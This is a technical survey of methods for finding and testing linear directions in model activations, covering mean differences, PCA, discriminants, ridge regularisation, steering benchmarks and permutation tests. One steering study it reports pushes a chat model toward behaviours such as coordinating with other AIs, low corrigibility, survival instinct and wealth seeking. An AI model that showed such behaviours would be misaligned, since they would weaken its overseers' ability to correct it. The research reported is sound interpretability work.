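Floyed's routine uses the labels to fix the sign. If w is a principal component, so is −w, and the software's choice between them is arbitrary. The routine projects both members of every training pair onto the component and reverses the sign if the positive member scores lower more often than higher. Without this step, an AUROC of 0.59 could just as well come out as 0.41, and directions from several runs could cancel when averaged. The difference of class means doesn't have this sign ambiguity.

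### Steering with each direction

Much of the direct evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations while it generates text and observe how the output changes. Steering with a direction is different from using it to read a signal, but it shows how much the estimates differ in practice.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, began with a theorem. Let h₊ and h₋ be the activations for a positive and a negative response to the same prompt. Among all fixed vectors v, the mean difference minimises the average of

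‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²,

the squared distance between the shifted negative activation and its positive partner. This is the familiar fact that the mean of a set of vectors has the smallest average squared distance to them.

The theorem therefore holds for almost any distribution, but its usefulness depends on whether squared distance is a suitable objective. Squared distance gives errors along directions that the later layers ignore the same weight as errors along directions that change the answer. The minimiser also depends only on the two class means, so pairing the negative responses with the wrong prompts would not change it. A low squared distance also does not imply good classification, since in the running example δ is the optimal shift but far from the best probe.

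Im and Li then compared four directions in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They used multiple-choice questions on seven behaviours, each with one answer that displays the behaviour and one that displays its opposite. They used the same layer for all four methods and chose each vector's multiplier from six values between 0.5 and 3, using a validation set. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer that displays the behaviour after steering towards that behaviour.

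| Behaviour | Mean difference | PC1 of differences | PC1 of activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 69 | 47 | 47 | 42 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 86 | 64 | 64 | 79 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 65 | 51 | 51 | 54 |
| Refusal | 88 | 64 | 65 | 79 |
| Self-awareness | 65 | 36 | 36 | 40 |
| Survival instinct | 62 | 55 | 55 | 43 |
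| Wealth seeking | 64 | 54 | 54 | 56 |

The mean difference has the highest figure on all seven behaviours, 7 to 29 percentage points above the better PCA direction. It also had the largest effect on all seven when Im and Li steered away from the behaviour.

Part of this advantage may come from vector length. Im and Li scaled the principal components to a length of one but left the mean difference at its original length, so a multiplier of 3 limited the PCA vectors to a length of 3, however far apart the classes were. The two PCA columns differ by less than half a point throughout, which would make sense if both vectors were too short to have much effect. Im and Li attribute the classifier's weaker results on corrigibility to length, because its vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean difference but was much shorter.

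Direction matters too, at least for corrigibility. When Im and Li projected the activations onto each vector, the positive and negative responses separated along the mean difference and the classifier's direction, but not along the PCA vectors. Comparing the vectors after scaling them all to the same range of lengths would show how much of the gap on the other behaviours is due to length and how much to direction.

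The ranking also depends on the task. Im and Li had GPT-4 rate free-form answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared steering towards each behaviour with steering away from it. The mean difference produced the largest change in rating for four behaviours, and the classifier did so for corrigibility (7.6 points against 2.3), survival instinct and wealth seeking. The PCA directions always changed the rating by less than one point.

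On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer by 7 to 53 points, while adding the classifier's vector raised it on every behaviour. A vector that moves negative examples to the positive mean also moves positive examples beyond it, into a region that neither class occupied. The mean difference still did better on average because its gains on the remaining questions were larger.

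### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for reading and steering concepts in language models, tests the directions on both tasks. For detection, each method scores every token of a passage, and passages with and without the concept are ranked by their mean score. For steering, another language model rates the generated text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

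| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The mean difference and a trained linear probe showed no statistically significant difference in detection performance. Under the Gaussian formula, the mean difference's AUROC corresponds to a separation of 2.2 and PCA's to 0.55. LAT and PCA also performed much worse as classifiers when passages with and without the concept were no longer balanced.

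The versions of PCA in the benchmark account for much of the gap. The method labelled PCA used only passages that contain the concept and centred them, so its covariance did not include the term δδᵀ/4. The covariance still included variation among the tokens in those passages. Only some of those tokens express the concept, so this variation plausibly explains why the method did better than random.

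In *AxBench*, LAT subtracts randomly paired activations. For two independent draws from the pooled data, the covariance of the difference is 2(Σ + δδᵀ/4), which has the same eigenvectors as the pooled covariance. Random pairing therefore has no advantage over PCA of the activations, apart from any effect of rescaling the differences. Neither method's score measures how well PCA could do with matched pairs in mixed order.

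The steering scores are less reliable than the detection scores because they depend on how strongly each method's direction is applied. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose sparse autoencoder directions and set the strength separately for each one. The autoencoders then steered far better than the benchmark had reported, though still not as well as a written instruction to the model. Jørgensen and Hansen did not retest PCA or the mean difference, so their results don't change the order of those methods. But they show that a low steering score can come from a poor choice of direction or strength within a method.

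### What PCA can do that the mean difference cannot

PCA is useful when there are no labels, and good pairs of inputs can make up for much of what is missing. In one well-known experiment, researchers gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looked for a direction that tracks which answer is true. They always subtracted the "no" version from the "yes" version, whichever was correct. The difference due to truth therefore changes sign from pair to pair, and centring removes only the average effect of the word "yes".

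*Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* compares the published results. Contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe so that its probabilities for the two versions in each pair add up to one, had a mean accuracy of 71.2% (standard deviation 3.2 points). The first principal component of the differences within pairs had a mean accuracy of 69.2% (standard deviation 4.7 points). The gap is small relative to these standard deviations, and the post attributes most of the performance to the pairs.

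Averaging before PCA also helps. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked each of three chat models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role under five prompts. For each role, they averaged the activations over all the responses that expressed it well enough, then ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 role vectors (some roles had two, for full and partial role-play). Averaging over so many responses removes most of the variation due to wording and topic, so the variation that remains is mostly between roles.

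PC1 ran from fantastical characters to roles close to the models' usual helpful manner. The default Assistant lay near one extreme of PC1 but at intermediate values on the other components. Lu and colleagues then computed a mean contrast, the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles the models fully played. The contrast's cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.60 at every layer of the three models and above 0.71 at the middle layer of each.

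A cosine of 0.71 is far higher than chance would produce for vectors with thousands of components, since two random directions would have a cosine near 0.01. But it also means that only half the squared length of the mean contrast lies along PC1. Lu and colleagues found the mean contrast as effective as PC1 for their interventions, and recommend it for other models because PC1 may not always correspond to the Assistant.

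PCA also gave more than one direction. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance among role vectors, and some of the later ones had a recognisable meaning, such as the contrast between collective and individual characters in two of the models. A single difference of means between the Assistant and everything else would not have revealed these later components.

A label with many values also needs several directions. With k classes, the differences between class means span at most k − 1 dimensions. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared ways of finding a subspace for the language of a text, using the same mathematics problems in eleven languages and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One method took the directions that separate the eleven language means. A second subtracted each problem's average over languages, scaled the remainders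 to the same length and ran PCA on them. With only two languages, the remainders for each problem would be plus and minus half the pair difference, so this method extends PCA on pairs in mixed order to many languages, and centring does it little harm. A third method was ordinary PCA of the activations, without language labels.

To measure each subspace, Punglia and colleagues took the change in activation between two translations of a problem and calculated the share of its squared length that the subspace's ten directions captured. The share was lowest in the intermediate layers. At these minimums, on held-out problems, the language means captured 24% to 45% and PCA within problems captured 30% to 46%. Ordinary PCA captured more than the language means in two of the four models (26.5% against 24.0%, and 34.6% against 32.8%). High-variance directions therefore overlapped strongly with the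 differences between languages, so a large share is not evidence that a subspace is specific to language.

Most of the change between translations lay outside all three subspaces. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, ten directions from PCA within problems captured 48% of the change and 100 captured 74%, measured on other problems from the set used for fitting. A random 100-dimensional subspace captured 2.8%. Some of the remaining change may not be due to language itself, since translation also changes the wording and the number of tokens.

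After the language subspaces were deleted, a retrained probe still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. A probe trained before the deletion often failed, with accuracy between 24% and 36% in three models when ten directions from the language means were removed. Ten directions can hold every difference among eleven means, so by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, removing them would have left linear predictors no advantage on the data used for fitting. But Punglia and colleagues fitted the subspaces on one set of problems and tested them on another. The retrained probe probably succeeded because the language means differ in somewhat different directions on the test problems, as with the imperfectly estimated δ above.

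They also applied the deletions while Qwen2.5-7B solved problems. Removing half the component along ten language directions raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%, but it lowered the share of responses in the language of the question from 99.8% to 80.6%. Fewer answers were both correct and in the right language than with no intervention. Removing one direction completely raised this joint measure slightly, from 62.6% to 64.2%. A subspace that captures more of the difference between languages is therefore not necessarily better to edit.

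Demixed PCA, a method from neuroscience, uses labels to find several components. For each labelled attribute, it replaces every activation with its class mean minus the overall mean. It then finds the low-rank linear map that best predicts these centred means from the original activations. The map consists of weights that read the attribute from the activations and directions used to reconstruct the centred means. With labels for sentiment and topic, the method gives separate components for each attribute. If the design is balanced, so that every topic has as many positive reviews as negative ones, the centred means for one attribute do not include the effect of the other.

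For a single two-class label, the solution has a closed form. The class averages are δ/2 and −δ/2 from the overall mean, and the best map is

(δδᵀ/4)(Σ + δδᵀ/4)⁻¹.

Its reconstruction direction is δ, the same as the mean difference. Its reading weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, the weights of the best linear probe. With fewer reviews than components, a researcher needs regularisation to compute these weights.

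## Correcting the direction for other variation within the classes

The mean difference weights each component by its gap, regardless of how much the component varies within a class. In the running example, the first component accounts for 19% of the gap between the two mean scores but 61% of the score's within-class variance. Giving it less weight would therefore reduce the gap only a little and remove much of the variance.

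### The optimal linear score

The best direction is the one that maximises the standardised separation w·δ / √(wᵀΣw). Writing v = Σ^(1/2)w turns the denominator into the length of v, and the separation becomes

v·(Σ^(−1/2)δ) / ‖v‖.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when v points along Σ^(−1/2)δ. Converting back gives

w = Σ⁻¹δ,

which statisticians call Fisher's linear discriminant. In the running example its separation is 3, against 1.2 for the mean difference.

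If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities at x is w·x plus a constant. No classifier, linear or not, can then rank reviews better than w·x does. If the covariances differ, the log-ratio also contains squares and products of the components, and a non-linear probe can do better.

Replacing Σ with the pooled covariance Σ + δδᵀ/4 changes the length of Σ⁻¹δ but not its direction, because the extra term maps every vector to a multiple of δ. Ordinary least-squares regression of the labels on the activations therefore gives the same probe direction.

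### Pattern and filter

Suppose an activation has two channels. Sentiment raises channel 1 by one unit and doesn't affect channel 2. Within each class, both channels have a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.9 because longer reviews lower channel 1 and raise channel 2. The mean difference is (1, 0), but the best probe is proportional to (1, 0.9).

Channel 2 carries no information about sentiment by itself. It gets a nonzero weight because adding it to channel 1 cancels most of the effect of length. The within-class variance of the score falls from 1 to 0.19 while the gap stays at 1, so the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.95.

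Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues drew the general distinction between patterns and filters for brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). The pattern, here δ, describes how the measurements change with the property, and the filter, here Σ⁻¹δ, describes how to combine the measurements to recover it. The two have the same direction when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, as it always is when the within-class variance is equal in every direction.

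A later brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, gives the limiting case, in which one channel equals the target minus some noise and the other equals that noise. The best predictor is their sum, so anyone who read the weights as importance would conclude that both channels matter equally, even though the second contains only noise.

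Multiplying a filter's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations converts the filter to a pattern. In the two-channel example, Σ(1, 0.9) = (0.19, 0), which points along the mean difference again. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this conversion because raw filters also give weight to sources that carry no relevant signal and only cancel correlated noise.

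The conversion depends on the quality of the probe because it returns the covariance of each component with the probe's score. If the score mostly tracked review length, the conversion would yield a pattern for length. With labelled data and a two-valued property, averaging gives δ directly, without a conversion.

The filter is the better choice for detection, because only the ranking of the scores matters. The pattern is the better choice for interventions and naming. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who has to know where a brain function originates before deciding which tissue to remove. A surgeon who relied on a filter could choose a region that merely helps to cancel noise. Steering has the same problem. In the two-channel example, adding (1, 0.9) to an activation would also raise channel 2, which a change of sentiment never does.

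Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, make the argument precise for two kinds of intervention:

- To make a later linear classifier with weights c ignore the property, a researcher needs c·δ = 0, since changing the property moves the activation by δ and the classifier's output by c·δ. Making c perpendicular to the filter does not ensure this.
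- To erase the property, a researcher must remove the pattern. In the two-channel example, projecting out the filter leaves a direction with an AUROC of 0.63, while projecting out the pattern leaves only channel 2, at 0.5.

LEACE, the erasure method described above, uses both vectors. It uses the filter to measure how much to remove, then subtracts that amount along the pattern. Fel and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder also has both, since its encoder works as a filter and its decoder as a pattern.

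All this presumes that δ reflects the property alone and not a nuisance such as negation.

### A family of directions between the two

The directions

w(κ) = (Σ + κI)⁻¹δ

connect the filter to the pattern, where I is the identity matrix and κ is a number the researcher chooses. This is called ridge regularisation. Along the eigenvectors of Σ, the weight on component i is

(u_i·δ) / (λ_i + κ).

Components with variance well above κ get nearly the same weight as in the full discriminant. For components with variance well below κ, the denominator is roughly constant, so their weights are roughly proportional to their gaps, as in the mean difference. Setting κ = 0 gives Σ⁻¹δ, and a very large κ gives the direction of δ.

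The table shows the running example with Σ and δ known exactly.

| κ | AUROC | Cosine with δ | Cosine with Σ⁻¹δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| very large | 0.81 | 1 | 0.62 |

Several familiar methods produce similar compromises.

In the two-class model, logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights ranges between the same two directions. Under a strong penalty, the weights stay small and point along δ, because the slope of the loss at zero weights is proportional to δ. With a weak penalty and far more reviews than components, they approach Σ⁻¹δ. With few reviews, some penalty is essential because a plane can separate the training classes completely. Scaling up that plane's weights then always lowers the loss, so no finite solution exists without a penalty.

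Partial least squares builds its direction in steps. The first step picks δ, the direction whose score has the greatest covariance with the label. After k steps, the direction is the best combination of δ, Σδ, …, Σ^(k−1)δ. In the running example with unlimited data, one, two and three steps give AUROCs of 0.81, 0.91 and 0.95.

Truncation keeps the k leading principal components and computes the full discriminant within them. It works well when the signal lies in those components, but it discards much of a signal that is spread across many. In the running example, three leading components give an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.95 for three steps of partial least squares. Ridge keeps every component but gives the low-variance ones less weight than the full discriminant does.

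Sparse discriminants, which force most weights to zero, have a related weakness. Their error guarantees get worse as the number of non-zero weights in Σ⁻¹δ grows, and all 100 are non-zero here.

### The price of estimating Σ

So far Σ was known. In practice a researcher estimates it from the same n reviews as δ, and a 100 × 100 covariance matrix has 5,050 distinct entries. Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, worked out what this costs when d and n are both large and of similar size. For Gaussian classes with equal numbers of reviews, their formulas imply

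separation ≈ Δ²√(1 − d/n) / √(Δ² + 4d/n) for the full discriminant,

separation ≈ ‖δ‖² / √(δᵀΣδ + (4/n)Σλ_i²) for the mean difference,

where Δ² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is the true squared separation, 9 in the running example.

Errors in the estimated means produce the term 4d/n, and errors in the estimated covariance produce the factor √(1 − d/n). Wang and Jiang analyse the two effects separately. With 110 reviews, estimating only the means and using the true Σ would give an AUROC of 0.96, while estimating only Σ and using the true means would give 0.74.

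Inverting the estimated covariance matrix amplifies its errors, because some combinations of components happen to vary very little in the sample and the inverse gives them enormous weight. With 110 reviews and 100 components, the inverse of the estimated covariance is on average about 15 times the true inverse. The error differs from one direction to another, so it can change the ranking of reviews, which a constant factor would not.

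The mean difference doesn't require inverting the within-class covariance matrix, so its formula has no factor of √(1 − d/n). Its sampling error, discussed in the previous section, enters only through the term (4/n)Σλ_i². If the within-class variance were equal in every direction, the two formulas would differ only by that factor, and the mean difference would perform better at every sample size.

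Ridge regularisation needs a longer formula. *A Large Dimensional Study of Regularized Discriminant Analysis Classifiers* (2017) proves that the error rate of the regularised discriminant converges to a fixed value as d and n grow together, even if the classes have different covariances. For equal covariances and equal class sizes, standard results on large random matrices give

separation ≈ A√(1 − D/n) / √(B + 4D/n), with

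A = Σ (u_i·δ)²/(λ_i + κ*),

B = Σ (u_i·δ)²λ_i/(λ_i + κ*)²,

D = Σ λ_i²/(λ_i + κ*)².

The quantity κ* is an effective ridge that exceeds the chosen κ because sampling error in the covariance acts like additional regularisation. It solves

κ = κ*(1 − (1/n)Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ*)).

D is roughly the number of components that the probe whitens. When κ = 0 and n > d, D equals d and the formula reduces to the one for the full discriminant. As κ grows, D shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches the one for the mean difference.

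The table applies the three formulas to the running example. The ridge column uses the κ with the highest expected AUROC.

| Reviews | Mean difference | Full discriminant | Ridge | Best κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.73 | no inverse | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 110 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.005 |

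The full discriminant overtakes the mean difference at about 120 reviews. With just over d reviews, it is worse than making no correction, and with fewer than d, the estimated covariance has no inverse. Ridge beats both over most of the table, including at 50 reviews, where the activation has twice as many components as reviews. The table's values are approximations for a typical sample, and individual probes fitted to 50 or 110 reviews will vary around them.

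Truncation does worse than ridge even when a large unlabelled corpus supplies the exact eigenvectors. When the researcher uses 110 reviews to compute the discriminant within the leading k eigenvectors, the best choice is k = 55, which gives an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.93 for ridge.

Full whitening is rarely feasible for a language model with thousands of components and a few thousand labelled texts. How much ridge can recover depends more on D, and therefore on the eigenvalues, than on d. If a few dozen directions hold most of the variance, a modest κ can correct for them while adding little sampling error.

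Wang and Jiang show that when class sizes are unequal, the usual threshold, halfway between the two estimated mean scores, assigns too many cases to the larger class, and they give a correction. This bias does not affect the AUROC.

### Choosing κ

Training accuracy doesn't help in choosing κ, because when there are more components than reviews, some linear probe will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

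The usual way to choose κ is to fit the probe with several values, each perhaps three times the last, and compare the results on held-out reviews. The average eigenvalue of Σ is a sensible centre for the range. As in cross-fitting, reviews from the same template should stay in the same split. Picking the best value makes its held-out AUROC slightly too high, as with the choice of k earlier, so the reported AUROC should come from a further set of reviews.

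Held-out performance determines κ only roughly. With 200 reviews in the running example, any value from 0.003 to 0.09 gives an expected AUROC within 0.02 of the best. With 100 held-out reviews, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which makes values in this range hard to tell apart. The choice within this range hardly matters for detection, but it matters for naming or intervention because the direction changes considerably even though the AUROC barely changes. Among values that perform about equally well, the largest gives the direction closest to the mean difference.

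*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of tuning on language models. Its method, the ridge-adaptive logistic probe, first standardises each raw coordinate to a variance of 1. It then fits a penalised logistic probe, choosing the penalty strength by validation accuracy, and refits on the training and validation data together. The paper tested the method at every layer of six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on six human-written datasets, and compared it with the mean difference and a logistic probe with a fixed, weak penalty.

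The table gives the test accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, at the layer with the best validation accuracy.

| Dataset | Mean difference | Fixed penalty | Tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| STSA (sentiment) | 92.5 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| Cities | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Common | 70.2 | 67.4 | 73.5 |
| CounterFact | 81.2 | 85.5 | 88.6 |
| HateXplain | 70.7 | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| Sarcasm | 87.2 | 93.2 | 93.4 |

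On Common and HateXplain, much as in the row for 110 reviews in the running example, a weakly regularised probe does worse than the mean difference and a well-regularised one beats both. On Common, this order holds in all six models. Averaged over all models and datasets, tuning the penalty improved accuracy by 3.1 percentage points over the fixed penalty and 4.0 over the mean difference. It also matched a much more elaborate method based on recursive feature machines (86.6% against 86.4%).

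Gao and colleagues standardised the coordinates for the logistic probes but not for the mean difference, so standardising may account for part of the gain over the mean difference.

The tuned probe was also less stable than the mean difference. Gao and colleagues refitted the directions 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the data, and compared the results. Cosine similarity, averaged over layers, had a median of 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the probe with a fixed penalty, and was higher still on average for the mean difference. Any two refits share most of their data, so all the figures would be lower for independent samples.

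### One huge coordinate

Standardising matters most when a few raw coordinates are far larger than the rest. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had this problem when they built probes for four affective states, such as sad versus happy, in eight chat models. For each state, they instructed the model to adopt one pole or the other, recorded its answers to 20 to 24 neutral questions under each instruction and took the mean difference. They then divided each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's within-class variance.

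Without the division, the probes for Google's Gemma 3 models failed. The separation between texts written to express each pole vanished or changed sign over whole ranges of layers. Martorell and Bianchi attribute this to a single coordinate that holds a large share of the variance in Gemma 3. One probe for a Qwen model, for bored versus interested, also needed the division.

For example, suppose 1,000 coordinates each have a within-class standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 0.2, and one more coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and no gap. With 24 answers per class, the estimated gap on that last coordinate is typically off by about 29. Using this estimate as the coordinate's weight adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2,900 to the scores, while the true gap in mean scores is 40, so the AUROC is close to 0.5. Dividing each estimated gap by the coordinate's variance gives the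 noisy coordinate almost no weight and raises the AUROC above 0.99.

The sign can flip if the evaluation texts differ along the large coordinate, because the probe multiplies that difference by a large weight whose sign is due to chance in the training sample.

Dividing each coordinate of δ by its variance gives Σ⁻¹δ with every correlation between coordinates set to zero. This requires only d variances and no matrix inversion, so 48 answers are enough. The ridge-adaptive probe approaches the same direction under a very strong penalty, because standardising the coordinates and converting the weights back each divide by the standard deviation.

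The shortcut cannot cancel correlated noise. In the two-channel example, both variances are already 1, so dividing by them leaves the AUROC at 0.76. The result also depends on the choice of axes, whereas ridge with κI gives an equivalent probe under any rotation.

Scaled directions can still work for intervention. Martorell and Bianchi steered each model both ways along its probes and had a judge model pick the response that better expressed the intended pole. The judge was right more often than chance for every model and state, with a median accuracy of 82%. They did not report the same test for the unscaled difference, so the result does not show which of the two steers better.

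### What held-out accuracy cannot select

The κ that reads a property best may not be the best one for an intervention. Fel and colleagues tested a range of directions on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their training set of 2,066 birds, every bird appears on its matching background, so a classifier can label the birds correctly from the background alone.

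They trained classifiers on the activations of DINOv2, a vision model whose weights they kept fixed, and penalized each classifier for using the activation along a chosen background direction. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. If the direction captures the background well, the classifier has to rely on the bird.

The candidates came from continuum regression, which picks the unit vector v that maximises

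R²(v) · V(v)^γ,

where R² is the squared correlation between the score and the label, and V is the variance of the score over all the images. At γ = 0 only the correlation counts, and the result is the full discriminant. At γ = 1 the product equals a quarter of the squared gap, so the mean difference maximises it. As γ grows without limit, the direction approaches PC1.

For γ between 0 and 1, this produces the same directions as the ridge family, because setting the derivative to zero gives (Σ + κI)⁻¹δ with κ = γV/(1 − γ). Values of γ above 1 go past the mean difference and favour high-variance directions.

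The full discriminant did worst, with a worst-group accuracy of about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a non-linear one. Accuracy rose quickly with γ, levelled off between 1 and 2, and fell as the direction turned towards PC1. Near γ = 1.5, the non-linear classifier was about 1.5 points more accurate than with the mean difference, while the linear classifier did not improve. Fel and colleagues attribute the poor result at γ = 0 to the low variance along the filter. The penalty acted on directions in which activations barely vary, so the classifier could still use background information from the other directions.

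Sampling error could account for some of it. Fel and colleagues estimated these directions from the validation set, which has only 512 images, of 256 birds, for an activation with 384 components. By Wang and Jiang's formula, a ratio of 384 to 512 halves the separation of the full discriminant even before errors in the means. A logistic probe did better than the full discriminant, which fits either explanation. Repeating the comparison with many more images would help distinguish them.

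A researcher who tuned γ for detection with plenty of data would have ended up near γ = 0, where the intervention worked worst. But the experiment does not establish that the mean difference is the best direction, because its plateau is wide and it covers only one vision model and one kind of intervention.

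## Testing that the signal is real and the direction reproducible

A probe can do well on held-out reviews by luck, especially if the researcher tried many layers and values of κ before choosing one of each. A small sample can also make a probe do badly when the signal is real. Sampling error explains both, and a researcher can usually calculate or simulate its size.

### Splitting by source text

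Suppose 100 reviews, half of them positive, supply 50 tokens each. A random split of the 5,000 tokens puts tokens from almost every review in both the training and test sets. With thousands of components available, the probe can learn to identify individual reviews by their subject or style and reproduce their labels. The held-out AUROC would then be high even if the activations contained no sentiment signal shared across reviews.

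The researcher should therefore assign each review entirely to one side of the split. Templates and matched pairs should also stay whole, as templates do in cross-fitting. Hai and Li followed both rules and found that splitting at random instead raised the AUROC by at most 0.011. The effect was small because, unlike in ordinary text, every context in their data appeared equally often with each label, so recognising the context didn't help predict the label.

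### How far chance moves the AUROC

If the scores have nothing to do with the labels, the held-out AUROC averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12n₊n₋)),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. The formula needs no Gaussian assumption. It requires only independent examples and scores without ties, because every arrangement of the labels along the ranking is then equally likely.

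With 50 examples in each class, σ₀ is 0.058, so a probe needs an AUROC of about 0.60 to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 500 in each class, 0.53 is enough. Counting tokens as independent examples makes the test far too lenient. For 5,000 tokens from 100 reviews, σ₀ would be 0.008, and an AUROC of 0.55 would appear to be six standard deviations above chance. If the tokens within each review have nearly the same score, the effective sample size is 100, and 0.55 is less than one standard deviation above chance.

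The formula applies to a single test set scored by a probe fitted to other data. Cross-validation violates this condition because it tests every example in turn, and each example also helps train the probes that score the others. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on random numbers in place of activations and found a standard deviation 17 to 31% larger than σ₀. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% had an actual rate of 7 to 11%. Using 1.4σ₀ instead lowered the rate to 2 to 4%. When they drew 1,000 examples from a pool of 680, however, the duplicates raised the rate to 12% even with 1.4σ₀.

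### Permuting labels through the whole pipeline

Choosing the best of many probes adds another source of false alarms. Suppose a researcher tests 32 layers with 50 examples in each class. If the layers' chance results were independent, the best would average 0.62, and at least one layer would pass the 5% test 81% of the time. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figures are lower, but no simple formula gives them.

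Shuffling the labels gives the answer by simulation:

1. Run the entire pipeline on the real labels, including the choice of layer and of κ, and record the final held-out AUROC.
2. Shuffle the labels and run everything again on the same activations.
3. Repeat the second step 999 times. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffled runs that match or beat the real AUROC, divided by 1,000.

A common mistake is to use the real labels to choose the layer and shuffle them afterwards. The search then inflates only the AUROC for the real labels.

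The shuffling has to match the structure of the data. With matched pairs, the researcher swaps labels within pairs. If each template has only one label, the researcher shuffles the labels of whole templates, and having few templates limits how small the p-value can be. For example, six templates, three with each label, allow only 20 assignments. Reversing every label also reverses the fitted direction and gives the same AUROC. At least two of the 20 assignments therefore match the observed AUROC, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, no matter how many reviews each template has.

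Testing several properties or models also raises the chance of at least one false alarm. On random features, Hai and Li found at least one in 83 to 95% of families of 24 tests. Dividing the significance level by 24 and using 1.4σ₀ reduced that share to 3% or less.

Inputs that contain no signal can be used to check the pipeline, but only if there are enough of them. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors that CLIP, a model of images and captions, assigns to photographs have structure that a random rotation would destroy. They applied two test statistics to each of two controls, images of random noise and vectors of random noise, and got p-values from 0.55 to 0.81. These four results are reassuring, but a faulty test with a 20% false-alarm rate would also pass four independent controls 41% of the time. Hai and Li's 400 to 1,000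 runs per setting were enough to measure the false-alarm rate.

### Adding up small differences

A researcher can also test for a signal without choosing a probe, by testing whether the class means differ. Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear predictor can extract information about the class only if the means differ.

The classical version, Hotelling's test, uses the estimated δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which requires inverting the estimated covariance matrix. In *Effect of High Dimension* (1996), Bai and Saranadasa showed that this test loses power as d approaches n. They proposed using the squared length of the estimated mean difference, minus the amount expected from noise alone. In *A Two-Sample Test for High-Dimensional Data* (2010), Chen and Qin improved on this by writing the squared length as a sum of products between pairs of observations and leaving out the product of each observation with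 itself. The result has expected value exactly ‖δ‖², even if the classes have different covariances, for the same reason that cross-fitting removes bias.

When there is no signal and the two classes have equal size and the same covariance, the statistic has a standard deviation of about √(32Σλ_i²)/n. The statistic adds up evidence from every component, so a thousand tiny differences count as much as one large difference if their squares sum to the square of the large one.

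The alternative is to test each component separately and compare the largest result with a threshold that allows for the number of components. This is the natural approach if one component carries the signal, but no single component stands out when the signal is diffuse. The table shows how many reviews each test needs for an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate, assuming 4,096 components of equal, known variance and a total separation of 3.

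| Components that share the signal | Test of the sum | Test of the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 |
| 100 | 100 | 220 |
| 4,096 | 100 | 1,900 |

The sum test needs the same number of reviews in every row because only the total matters. A researcher who doesn't know how far the signal is spread can run both tests, each at half the significance level.

Unequal variances weaken the sum test because the largest eigenvalues dominate Σλ_i². In the earlier example, where 1,000 coordinates have a gap of 0.2 and one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and no gap, the test would need thousands of reviews to find the difference. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation first would reduce this to a few dozen. The normal approximations of Bai and Saranadasa and of Chen and Qin also fail if one eigenvalue dominates, so it is safer to compute p-values by shuffling the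 labels.

### When a probe finds nothing

A failed test may mean that the signal is absent or that the sample was too small to show it. Hai and Li work out how large a sample is enough when only a share α of the texts carries any sign of the property. They assume that the remaining texts score, on average, halfway between the two classes, whatever their label.

The AUROC compares a random positive text with a random negative one. Both carry the signal with probability α², and the gap between them is then the full separation s. With probability 2α(1−α) only one does, and the gap is s/2. With probability (1−α)² neither does, and the comparison is a coin toss. The best possible AUROC is therefore

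α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1−α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1−α)²/2.

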